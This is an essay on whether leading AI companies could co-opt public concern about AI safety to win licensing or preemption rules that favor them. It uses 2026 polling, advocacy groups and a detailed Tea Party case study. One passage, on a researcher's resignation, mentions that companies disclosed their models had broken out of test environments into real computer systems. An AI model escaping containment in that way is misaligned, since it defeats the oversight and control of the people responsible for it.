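# Can grassroots concern about AI safety be captured by leading AI companies seeking favorable rules?

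## What capture would mean, and what the public wants from AI rules

Artificial intelligence became an election issue in the United States during 2025 and 2026. About two thirds of Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of it. A few campaign groups ask governments to pause or ban the most advanced systems, and several hundred local groups fight the data centers that house the computers those systems run on. Over the same period, the companies that build the most capable models have also been asking for federal rules. This raises the suspicion that worried citizens will supply the political pressure and the companies will decide what the resulting law contains. Such an outcome is usually called capture, a term that covers several different things.

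A grassroots movement here means people who organize around a shared demand, mostly on their own initiative, in local groups or loose networks. An incumbent is a company that already leads its market, in this case a developer of the most capable AI models. Regulatory capture happens when officials make or apply regulation to benefit the regulated industry instead of the public. It has two forms, which work in opposite directions.

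In entry-barrier capture, the industry gains from strict rules because they keep competitors out. American trucking is a clear example. From 1935 until Congress loosened the system in 1980, a firm needed a certificate from a federal commission to haul most kinds of goods between states, and existing truckers could object to its application. The rules were a nuisance to established firms, but those firms lobbied hard to keep them. In corrosive capture, the industry persuades officials to weaken rules, delay them or leave them unenforced. The usual example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the plane's safety certification to Boeing's own employees, and after two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee in 2020 blamed both the company and the agency's poor oversight.

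An AI company might want either kind. If it expects to get a licence and expects smaller rivals to struggle, it might welcome a licensing regime, which requires developers to get official permission before they train, release or sell a model. It might instead want a mild federal law that mainly preempts, or overrides, stricter state laws on the same subject. The public would hear both described as "AI safety legislation".

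Movement capture, by contrast, occurs when outsiders change the goals or methods of a movement that depends on them for money or access. It can happen without any law passing.

### The steps capture would need

For public worry to end in rules that favor the incumbents, five things have to be true.

1. There is a movement with demands of its own.
2. A company has something to gain from a different demand, or from one particular version of the movement's demand.
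3. The company has a channel of influence, such as money, access, or a hand in drafting, that reaches the movement or the lawmakers who listen to it.
4. Lawmakers adopt a rule that differs from what the movement wanted.
5. The company benefits from that rule.

Capture requires all five steps. Suppose campaigners want a halt to the training of more powerful models, and Congress instead passes a licence requirement that exempts every model already on sale. If an incumbent paid the campaign groups, and the groups then dropped the halt and endorsed the bill, all five steps are present. If the campaigners wanted exactly that licence from the start, the company was lucky that they already agreed with it. If the licence costs the company more than it gains from reduced competition, the company does not benefit. And if the company never had any influence over the campaigners or their allies in Congress,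 they played no part in any capture.

Companies often capture regulators without any movement being involved, so the public can end up with a bad law even if a movement avoids capture. This is the bystander case. The five steps describe another route, and the best-studied case of outside interests trying something like it is the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009.

### The movement in late 2026

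Whether the worry about AI amounts to one movement is debatable. The groups that campaign on the danger of the technology itself are small. PauseAI, an international group with national branches, drew about 300 people to a London protest in February 2026, its largest until then, according to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants the field to broaden its appeal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. PauseAI's November 21 rally for a formal moratorium drew around 1,000, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

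ControlAI focuses more on persuading legislators than on mobilizing the public. A team of three persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Encode, a youth-led American group, works through state bills and has made progress by pairing its youth advocacy with legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Neither group needs a large membership for this work, so it is hard to compare them with PauseAI by size.

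Opposition to data centers is on a different scale. The founder's essay counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states, a number that more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. It credits local opposition with stalling over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocking or delaying a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures ended a project. These people are mostly angry about water, electricity bills, noise and landscape, and the essay concedes that none of them are protesting artificial intelligence in the abstract. Calling them part of an AI safety movement claims support they may not have given.

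The camps do sometimes work together, though. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. On December 5 the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the British group Pull The Plug led hundreds of people through central London behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

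On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The public was already primed for such a warning because both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

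Skeptics have long read such warnings from insiders as advertising, a way to make the product look all-powerful. Madison Mills's *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview, reports that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt" and that he had given up his equity to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. About a week later, campaigners gathered outside Downing Street, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) tied the event to an Anthropic researcher's warning of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade.

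Attention on that scale is not the same as organization. In late November Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described the grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates used to work in grassroots advocacy full time and was appealing for donations, so the description is partly a pitch. If it is right, companies have apparently not given these groups much money, and a modest amount would have a large effect.

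### What the groups ask for

These groups march together, but their demands differ a good deal. The table takes the demands from the groups' proposals, the bills they have sponsored and, for the data-center opponents, what they fight for locally.

| Group | Main demand | Does it want licences for AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international pause on training the most powerful general systems until developers can show they are safe | In effect yes: an international agency would approve large training runs and releases |
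| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Yes: licences for powerful systems that fall short of the ban |
| Encode | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and, in an earlier bill, liability for catastrophic harm | No |
| Data-center opponents | Local power to refuse or delay a project, and protection from its water and electricity costs | No: the permits at issue are for buildings |
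| Pull The Plug | Democratic oversight and regulation, with no particular mechanism | Unspecified |

PauseAI's published proposal has long included an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes licences for AI developers and operators of very large computing clusters. Encode's demands appear in two California bills it co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, which would have let the state's attorney general sue developers, and signed a milder transparency law in 2025.

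A licensing law would therefore not prove capture. Two of the best-known groups asked for a rule requiring official permission before training, apparently without meaning to help the incumbents, whose main activity they want to stop. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US who came to AI from environmental policy, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the lesson of the climate fight was "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative." He complained that some people in AI safety still sort the frontier companies into good and bad.

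A gap between the licence campaigners asked for and the licence that passes could be evidence of capture. PauseAI wants permission to be hard for everyone to get, above all the leading developers. A law that approved existing models with little scrutiny and put the burden on new entrants would also be called licensing, but it would be nearly the opposite policy.

### What the polls show

Most of the public belongs to none of these groups, and lawmakers will weigh its opinion more heavily than any petition. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys with different wordings and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. The percentages still vary a lot with the wording, mainly depending on whether people can choose a middle answer.

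Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults in a national panel said in June and July 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found 66% in favor of more regulation and 12% in favor of less, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanting more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows AI development, and 9% said they should not.

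There is less agreement on what the rules should do. In an October 2025 survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also reports in its headline that people want to slow AI rather than stop it. De Simone's claim that a pause is "broadly popular" therefore holds when the alternative is carrying on as before, but not when people can choose to slow down instead. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits, which is a reason to rely more on Quinnipiac here, although the results probably differ mainly because the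 polls offered different options.

Opposition to superintelligence is firmer. Just before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. That position is closer to the ban ControlAI seeks than to the pause PauseAI seeks.

The evidence is mixed on whether opinion shifted along with attention in September. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since, standing at 52% again in June 2026. Annenberg's "too little" figure rose from 65% to 68% between spring and summer, within the margin of error. Both surveys came before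 Coxon's resignation. Of the later surveys, Navigator found support for more regulation up six points since December 2025, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern.

Other autumn polls appear to show less change. In Quinnipiac's, 53% said AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed by the Associated Press and NORC from September 24 to 28 thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll had found 71% for "too fast" (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The polls used different panels, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline, but the two results fit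 poorly with the view that September transformed public opinion.

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, found that worry about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, according to its founder's essay. The figure seems to come from the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe released in July 2025. If so, it predates the escaped models and the resignation by more than a year. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both findings can be right, since the surveys used different questions and covered different mixes of countries at different times. Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, with 52% telling Quinnipiac they worry more about humans using AI to do harm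 and 33% more about autonomous AI agents.

The sharpest change in any of these surveys was in opposition to new local data centers. Annenberg found that 49% of people opposed them in their area in February and March, and 61% did in June and July. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Over 1,200 people answered both times, so a change in who was surveyed can't explain the increase. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of 1,397 adults opposed an AI data center in their community, most often because of electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

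A randomized trial of 3,467 British adults fits this pattern. The Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, published it in March 2026, and the group's founder describes it in an essay. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness to act where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had already argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about their own death and misjudge exponential growth. Several of them work for Seismic, whose strategy is to talk about concrete harms, so they had a stake in the conclusion, but the trial and the 800 local groups support it.

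Most of this is awkward for an incumbent that hopes to use public concern to win licensing rules. The angriest part of the public cares about water bills, and it isn't obvious how to turn that concern into a rule about who may train a model. Distrust of the companies is also intense. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. A company that openly led a campaign for licensing would probably damage it.

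The polls leave more of an opening on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In Annenberg's spring survey of 1,330 adults, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and a third weren't sure. A lobbyist could cite that as a mandate for a single national law. But the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June poll by a group that favors strong rules, reports that overriding state AI laws did worst among several proposals tested on voters. Mandatory safety standards won every comparison that included them. People evidently can want Washington to lead without wanting it to cancel what their state has done. A lawmaker who knows only that people want federal leadership could pass a weak federal law in good conscience, and that would be corrosive capture presented as safety.

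### Should anyone build a movement at all?

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that the campaigners should not be trying to raise a mass movement. Members of a movement commit to a loose idea and a specific demand, and they judge success by the demand, so changing it feels like betrayal. But useful AI policy has to keep changing because the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand within a couple of years. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the dead. Nobody can see the risk of extinction go down, so leaders of an AI safety movement would have nothing to point to when they wanted to change course.

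Leicht argued that a movement in that position drifts and that more attractive causes nearby, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to corporations, take it over. He calls this capture, though he fears capture by populism, not by a company. He also expected existing support to suffer. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht credits the appearance of genuine, unprompted opposition for the result. If funders had visibly incubated that opposition, the moratorium's backers could have dismissed it as astroturf. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and Encode is his model.

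Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, gave Transformer the opposing view in spring 2026, calling Leicht's position part of the field's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI whatever the safety community does, and that organized constituencies will shape the result. In his view, persuasion alone will never match the industry's money, so the cause needs allies who have votes and grievances of their own.

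Much depends on what would happen without the movement. Leicht assumes that diffuse public support keeps influencing lawmakers if nobody interferes with it, and the moratorium vote is good evidence that it sometimes does. But that was a vote to block something. Writing a law requires people involved in the drafting who can tell a good clause from a bad one, and diffuse support doesn't supply them.

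His forecast of drift has partly come true. PauseAI was still asking for a pause in November 2026, as it had in February, with a crowd three times as large. But the December march in London was close to what he described. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers copyright, surveillance, misinformation, public services and the environment before making a general call for regulation.

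A crowd like that would be of little use to an incumbent seeking a licence, because its one fixed conviction is that big technology companies have too much power. The narrow expert group that Leicht prefers is better able to spot a clause that favors the incumbents, but it is also easier to steer because it is small, short of money and on speaking terms with the companies' lobbyists.

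## How organized interests steered the Tea Party, and where they failed

The Tea Party, a conservative movement against President Barack Obama's economic program, lasted about five years. Unlike AI safety groups, it drew hundreds of thousands of people to its rallies and had wealthy sponsors from its first weeks. Political scientists and economists have studied it closely, even measuring the rain that fell on its protests, so there is unusually good evidence on how far money can steer a movement.

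### How it began

On February 19, 2009, a month after Obama took office, the CNBC reporter Rick Santelli attacked a federal plan to help homeowners with their mortgages and called on live television for a "Chicago Tea Party". The name recalled the colonists who dumped taxed tea into Boston harbor in 1773. A few protests had already taken place, but Vanessa Williamson, who co-wrote a book on the movement, told Catalyst (2017) that they often drew only a few dozen people. Their signs made all kinds of demands, including "states' rights".

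National advocacy organizations made this bigger. The two best known were FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, free-market groups that relied on money from billionaires and from industries opposed to taxes and regulation. With some smaller conservative groups, they staged about 20 coordinated protests that February, according to *The Tea Party* (Rafail and McCarthy, 2023). They then set up a website where anyone could plan a local rally for April 15, the deadline for income tax returns. Conservative organizations had tried to start something like this several times before with little success, but this time people held more than 1,000 rallies on a single day.

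Rafail and McCarthy attribute the difference to timing. The recession had made people afraid about money, and Obama's election had alarmed white Christian conservatives who felt they were losing status. Sponsors controlled neither, but they had already built support for their message. Rich conservatives had funded campaigns against taxes and public spending for decades, and by 2009 a large part of the public agreed with the slogans.

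Conservative media gave the Tea Party an audience. Fox News ran at least 20 segments and 73 promotional spots about the protests within eight days, according to a count by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, cited in *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (Williamson, Skocpol and Coggin, 2011). Talk radio and blogs also promoted the protests on a smaller scale.

People who met at the rallies later founded local groups. In October 2011, Skocpol and Williamson estimated in *Making Sense of the Tea Party* that there were 850 to 1,000 groups, with about 200,000 committed activists who met regularly and kept watch on Republican officeholders. Rafail and McCarthy, who spent nearly a decade collecting data, identified 3,587 groups that existed at some point between 2009 and 2014, and between 140,000 and 310,000 dedicated activists. The estimates of activists are closer than the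 counts of groups, probably because many groups were tiny or short-lived.

The national organizations did surprisingly little for these groups beyond maintaining the websites. With rare exceptions, they gave no money and did not help chapters find one another. A sponsor steers a movement most easily by threatening to withdraw something it needs, as foundations could with civil rights groups that depended on their grants, but the Tea Party's sponsors had almost nothing to withdraw.

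### Members and sponsors wanted different things

Williamson, Theda Skocpol and John Coggin sat in on meetings and interviewed activists in Massachusetts to find out who the Tea Party's members were. For their later book, Skocpol and Williamson spent months at meetings and rallies in Virginia, Maine, Massachusetts and Arizona, according to a review in Washington Monthly. They interviewed dozens of activists for about an hour each because surveys come with "precooked" answers, Skocpol told Harvard Magazine (*Vanessa Williamson and Theda Skocpol study Tea Party conservatism*, 2012). In a lecture covered by Harvard Gazette (*your grandparents tea party*, 2012), Skocpol described the members as "grandma and grandpa": older, almost all white, a little better educated than average, and living in modest houses with pictures of their grandchildren.

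Tea Party supporters judged government programs by whether they thought the recipients deserved them, rather than opposing government in general. Many collected Social Security, Medicare or veterans' benefits, and most regarded those as earned through a lifetime of work. They were angry about Medicaid, food stamps and college grants for low-income students, which they thought went to "freeloaders", a word they applied to immigrants, minorities and young adults.

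The sponsors, by contrast, wanted to abolish regulations, cut taxes on business and the wealthy, and privatize Social Security and Medicare. In August 2010 Dick Armey, a former House majority leader and wealthy business lobbyist who chaired FreedomWorks, published an opinion piece in USA Today headlined "Let's Upend Social Security". Retirees who relied on Social Security could go to rallies that FreedomWorks promoted while its chairman argued for dismantling the program.

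Interviews with dozens of people can't establish how common a view was among 200,000, and Skocpol and Williamson openly oppose the movement's politics. Still, Republican politicians seem to have understood their supporters the same way. In April 2011 the House passed a budget that would have replaced traditional Medicare with payments toward private insurance, but only for people then under 55. The plan, which failed in the Senate, would not have affected most Tea Party members because they were too old.

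Some members noticed the gap. Williamson and colleagues cite a June 2010 declaration in which activists voiced concern about FreedomWorks's influence, and a post a month later in which a Houston group distanced itself from a Tea Party Express spokesman. A Republican political action committee in California had created the Tea Party Express to run bus tours and raise money for candidates, and many local activists never accepted it as part of the movement.

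### Which part of the movement moved votes

Such friction matters little if sponsors can get what they want from Congress anyway. *Tea Party Influence* (Bailey, Mummolo and Noel, 2011) tested that by measuring the movement's strength in each congressional district in four ways.

The researchers counted activists from sign-ups on the websites of national Tea Party organizations and from donors to the Tea Party Express, an average of about 402 people per district. They measured public sympathy with a survey that averaged 127 responses per district. They also recorded which candidates the national groups had endorsed and which House members joined the Tea Party Caucus. The four measures were only weakly related to one another. In 2010, FreedomWorks endorsed 113 candidates and the Tea Party Express endorsed 138, but only 55 candidates were on both lists.

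In the 2010 election, having about 360 more Tea Party activists in a district was associated with a Republican vote share 2.9 percentage points higher, after Bailey and colleagues controlled for the district's past voting, incumbency, spending and demographics. In a placebo test, the same activist counts did not "predict" the results of 2006 and 2008, before the movement existed, which suggests that they were not just a marker for districts that had always leaned Republican. Comparing each district's 2010 result with its 2008 result halved the estimate, but it held up. Public sympathy for the Tea Party failed the same check, since sympathetic districts had already been voting Republican.

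FreedomWorks's endorsement was associated with about 2.4 extra points, though it is hard to tell whether the group helped its candidates or picked strong ones. Adam Brandon, its vice president for communications, told Bailey and colleagues that at first it backed only candidates who agreed with its fiscal program and could win. As the season went on, grassroots activists pushed the group into endorsing long shots too.

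The results for votes in Congress are more relevant to capture. Bailey and colleagues analyzed four House votes from 2011 on which Republicans split and estimated how each kind of strength changed the chance that a Republican took the Tea Party position. For activists, the table compares a district one standard deviation below the average number with one that is one standard deviation above it. The ranges come from different versions of the analysis.

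| House vote, 2011 | Many local activists | Public sympathy | FreedomWorks endorsement | Member of Tea Party Caucus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a stopgap budget, March | 17 to 27 points more likely | No clear effect | No clear effect | 18 to 24 points more likely |
| Against raising the debt ceiling, August | 12 to 16 points more likely | No clear effect | No clear effect | 10 to 21 points more likely |
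| Against extending the Patriot Act, February | 10 to 11 points more likely | No clear effect | Less likely, on weak evidence | No clear effect |
| To cut funding for a fighter jet engine, February | 18 to 30 points more likely | No clear effect | Over 40 points more likely | No clear effect |

Activists mattered in all four cases, but public sympathy, which polls measure, mattered in none. One weakness is that the count of activists comes from the national groups' own websites, so it partly measures how well those groups recruited. But if their recruiting fully explained the result, their endorsements should have mattered more often than they did.

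The exception is the vote on the jet engine, which budget hawks called pork and the House speaker supported because it meant jobs in his home state. Few voters had heard of it. FreedomWorks wrote to House members warning that it would treat the vote as a key one in its annual scorecard. The group had also taken positions on the large budget votes, with no visible result. Bailey and colleagues conclude that lobbying by such groups can be powerful on votes that get little public attention, but that larger political pressures outweigh it on prominent ones.

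Lobbying by FreedomWorks is a likelier explanation for how the candidates it endorsed acted on the engine than their dislike of wasteful spending, because they behaved like ordinary Republicans on the budget and the debt ceiling. But local activists pushed in the same direction on the engine, so even FreedomWorks's one clear success does not show it overriding Tea Party members.

Rafail and McCarthy found something similar in the 2010 Republican primaries. The number of protests in a district predicted how many challengers ran but not who won, and the reverse was true for the number of local groups.

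### The effect of turnout

Places with many activists may differ from other places in ways researchers didn't think to measure. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) gets around this problem by using rainfall. Rain keeps people away from rallies, and whether it rains on a given day is close to random.

They compared counties with the same chance of rain on an April day and similar populations, past votes and economic conditions. On April 15, 2009, some got at least a tenth of an inch of rain and others stayed dry. Lasting political differences between the two groups should then come from the rallies. As a check, they reran the analysis using rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no other date produced a combined effect as large.

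Dry counties had about 13% more local organizers than average in 2010, and their rallies a year later were roughly twice the size they would have been otherwise. In October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts, where the overall average was 12%. The Republican share of the House vote was about 1.5 points higher in dry counties. House members from dry districts cast roughly one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 scored by the American Conservative Union, and Democratic incumbents there were about 9 points more likely to retire.

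Madestam and colleagues estimate that each additional protester led to about 12 more Republican votes, and that the rallies as a whole brought the party between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes in 2010. I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

Rain also cut newspaper coverage of the movement by a fifth or more that week, so some of the effect may have come through the press rather than the crowd. Reports of rally sizes conflicted, and the data covered 542 rallies, but Rafail and McCarthy later found at least 1,022. Madestam and colleagues warn that the low end of their statistical range gives a much smaller national effect.

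The two studies appear to disagree about Congress. Bailey and colleagues found no general move to the right among Republicans from activist districts after controlling for those members' earlier votes. But they looked only at Republicans in 2011, while the rainfall study covered both parties in 2009 and 2010. Bailey's measure also places members relative to one another, so it can miss a shift by the whole party.

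The rain result is strong evidence against the idea that sponsors alone created the movement. FreedomWorks and its allies offered the same date, theme and website to wet and dry counties, but more ordinary people turned up and met each other in the dry ones, and the difference was still visible more than a year later. Skocpol and Williamson's interviews support this, since many local organizers had been strangers until a rally. Yet the sponsors also wanted the results, more Republican votes and a more conservative House, and got them without having to mislead anybody.

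### How the local groups vanished

The movement was short-lived. More than 2,000 local groups were active in 2011 and 2012, but by the end of 2014 only 274 showed even minimal activity. Tax Day rallies fell from over 1,000 in 2009 to 22 in 2014. Activists had decided that protests didn't work and turned to discussion meetings, book clubs and invited speakers, which kept them busy but out of the news. Rafail and McCarthy also blame the easing of the recession, fear of government repression, and the loose structure the sponsors had set up, which left chapters with no way to help one another. Having a Tea Party politician in office locally did not help groups survive.

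In a sample of nearly 92,000 Tea Party blog posts from 2009 to 2018, taxes and spending also gradually gave way to generic conservative talking points. Only a few national organizations remained, with websites, mailing lists and a famous name. Rafail and McCarthy call the movement's path "top-down, bottom-up, top-down".

The Tea Party came closest to movement capture in that last stage. By then most members had left, and few remained to object to what the national organizations said in their name.

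### The tobacco industry's earlier part

Some of those organizations had a long corporate history. Amanda Fallin, Rachel Grana and Stanton Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, searched the tobacco industry's internal documents and found that companies had tried since the 1980s to create a grassroots smokers' rights movement. The companies also funded outside groups, including Citizens for a Sound Economy, which split in 2004 into FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity. The researchers concluded that the Tea Party grew partly out of "decades of work by the tobacco industry and other corporate interests" (quoted in DeSmog's *TEA Party*, 2013).

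The documents are good evidence about the sponsors, showing where some of the money came from and that the organizations already knew how to create the appearance of popular support. Both organizations later opposed smoke-free laws and tobacco taxes. The National Cancer Institute funded the research. UCSF's *Tea Party Organizations Have Ties To Tobacco Industry Dating Back To 1980s* (2013) reports that Glantz urged tobacco control advocates to "be very aware" of the connections. Glantz has long campaigned against the industry, but that does not change what the documents show.

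The payments are much weaker evidence about the members' motives. A payment to a Washington group in the 1990s cannot show why a retired couple in Virginia went to a rally in 2009, and Skocpol and Williamson do not list cigarettes among the members' concerns. The payments also cannot explain the movement's timing, since the same circle of organizations had tried for years to start a mass movement and failed.

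### What the sponsors got, and what they did not

The surest gains were organizational. FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity used their ties to the Tea Party to expand their email lists, promote their favorite ideas and get their leaders into the news, and they could keep these gains after the rallies stopped.

They also got a Republican Party less willing to compromise on taxes, spending and regulation, which mostly gave them power to obstruct. Rafail and McCarthy found few major legislative victories, and even the votes in the table were often defeats, since the stopgap budget and the debt ceiling increase both passed. The large tax cut came in 2017, when Congress lowered business rates and reduced the number of people who had to pay estate tax. Both changes matched old Tea Party demands, but almost all the local groups had disappeared by then, so the movement can claim only indirect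 credit.

The sponsors lost on spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2017 tax law would add about $1.9 trillion to the national debt over ten years, even after allowing for economic growth. Matt Kibbe, who had run FreedomWorks, complained in early 2018 that Republicans had removed the last restraint on the budget. Skocpol and Williamson had predicted in 2011 that Republicans would quickly cut Medicare benefits if they took full control after the next election. Republicans did not win full control until 2016, after Trump had campaigned on a promise not to cut Medicare or Social Security, and they then left both programs largely alone.

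The sponsors' priorities were taxes and regulation, not immigration. But members wanted the government to block illegal immigration and round up people without papers, and local groups held rallies for tougher enforcement. In June 2014 Dave Brat, an economics professor, beat the House majority leader, Eric Cantor, in a Virginia primary after attacking him over immigration. Brat had almost no help from the national Tea Party groups.

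The sponsors who built the Tea Party's organizations could not choose who would use them next. The local data don't support the view that the turn to Trump was the same members getting their way. Many activists had cheered Trump's false claims about Obama's birthplace, but most were sharply critical of him as a candidate. Rafail and McCarthy found no link between local Tea Party activism and support for Trump in the 2016 primaries or the general election. The few remaining activists came to support him only after he had won. In 2020 Jenny Beth Martin, the longtime president of Tea Party Patriots, wrote to supporters that the administration's pandemic spending went "against everything we've stood for" and asked what they thought, but she continued to support Trump.

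### Manufactured, authentic or both

Researchers still disagree about how to characterize the Tea Party. Thousands of groups ran themselves, and a shower of rain changed how many organizers a county had a year later. Both facts are hard to reconcile with accounts that treat the movement as a creation of elites with no real base. Jacobin's *The Tea Party Revisited* (2012) rejects the astroturf reading from the left and argues that the Tea Party was merely a new name for the old conservative Republican base. The survey evidence on members' opinions largely fits this view, although it leaves open why that base suddenly organized in 2009.

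Skocpol and Williamson describe the Tea Party as a hybrid of grassroots activism, media promotion and elite money. Rafail and McCarthy mostly agree, but they stress that the ties among the three were thin and that the balance changed from year to year. Rafail and McCarthy's account fits the evidence best. It also implies that whether the Tea Party was astroturf has a different answer for February 2009, 2011 and 2018.

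The Tea Party meets the first three of the five steps capture requires: a movement with its own demands, sponsors with different ones, and channels of influence through lists, endorsements and lobbying. It falls short at the fourth, a rule that departs from what the members wanted. Sponsors did well where members already agreed with them but mostly failed where the two sides disagreed in public, as they did over Social Security.

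### How far the comparison with AI goes

Amy Kremer, an original Tea Party leader who now works at Humans First, wrote in a Washington Times opinion piece on April 8, 2026, that "monied interests" first fought the Tea Party and then co-opted it when they could not stop it. Kremer sees technology billionaires doing the same to MAGA, Trump's movement, by claiming to speak for it while its supporters worry about data centers, electricity costs, lost jobs and chatbots that have harmed children.

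That account gets only half the history right. National organizations coordinated the first protests, rather than arriving late to a movement they had opposed. It is also a participant's version, since Kremer went on to chair the Tea Party Express, which a Republican political committee created, and now campaigns for AI rules. But the fieldwork did find the gap between sponsors and members that Kremer describes.

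The capture Kremer describes also differs from the kind that would produce a licensing law. In the article, the companies want to avoid rules, and they promise to spend hundreds of millions of dollars against candidates who support regulation. This is corrosive capture, which works best if worried voters stay quiet. A company that wanted a licensing law to shut out its rivals would need those voters to speak up and then accept its version of the law.

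The Tea Party is a discouraging model for that plan in one respect. Its members and sponsors were both angry at the government, whereas people who worry about AI are often angry at the companies themselves. No AI company has spent decades persuading the public to want licences, as rich conservatives had done with lower taxes. An incumbent would have to work through others, or through lawmakers.

Bailey and colleagues found no detectable effect of public sympathy for the Tea Party on votes, so the large majorities who tell pollsters they want AI regulation may have little influence unless they organize. Opponents of data centers have about as many local groups as Skocpol and Williamson counted for the Tea Party in 2011, but those groups focus on zoning boards and electricity rates.

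The Tea Party also had an easier job. Its activists mostly wanted Congress to refuse things, and anyone could check whether a member had voted no. They could use a Republican primary, where about half the voters favored the movement, to punish a member who voted yes. People worried about AI are spread across both parties and want Congress to pass something. Details such as whether a licensing bill exempts models already on sale, or how it defines the developers it covers, get as little attention as the jet engine did. On the jet engine vote, local activists happened to want the same thing as the lobbyists. On an exemption for existing models, PauseAI and an incumbent would want opposite things, and few people worried about AI would know that the vote was taking place.

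## How a licence can protect the companies that already have one

How much an incumbent gains from an exemption for existing models depends on how much money and time developers must spend to get a licence, which varies by company. Companies already in the market benefit overall only if the rule burdens their current or potential rivals more than it burdens them.

### Why a company might welcome a rule

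The economist George Stigler's classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) concludes that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mostly serves it. A few firms each gain enough from a favorable rule to pay for lobbyists, while the millions of customers who each lose a little rarely organize. Stigler thought an industry with that kind of influence would usually prefer control over who may enter the market to a subsidy, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. He accepted, though, that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry that doesn't want it.

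Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rather have courts apply old, general law on fraud and injury than have Congress write new statutes for each technology.

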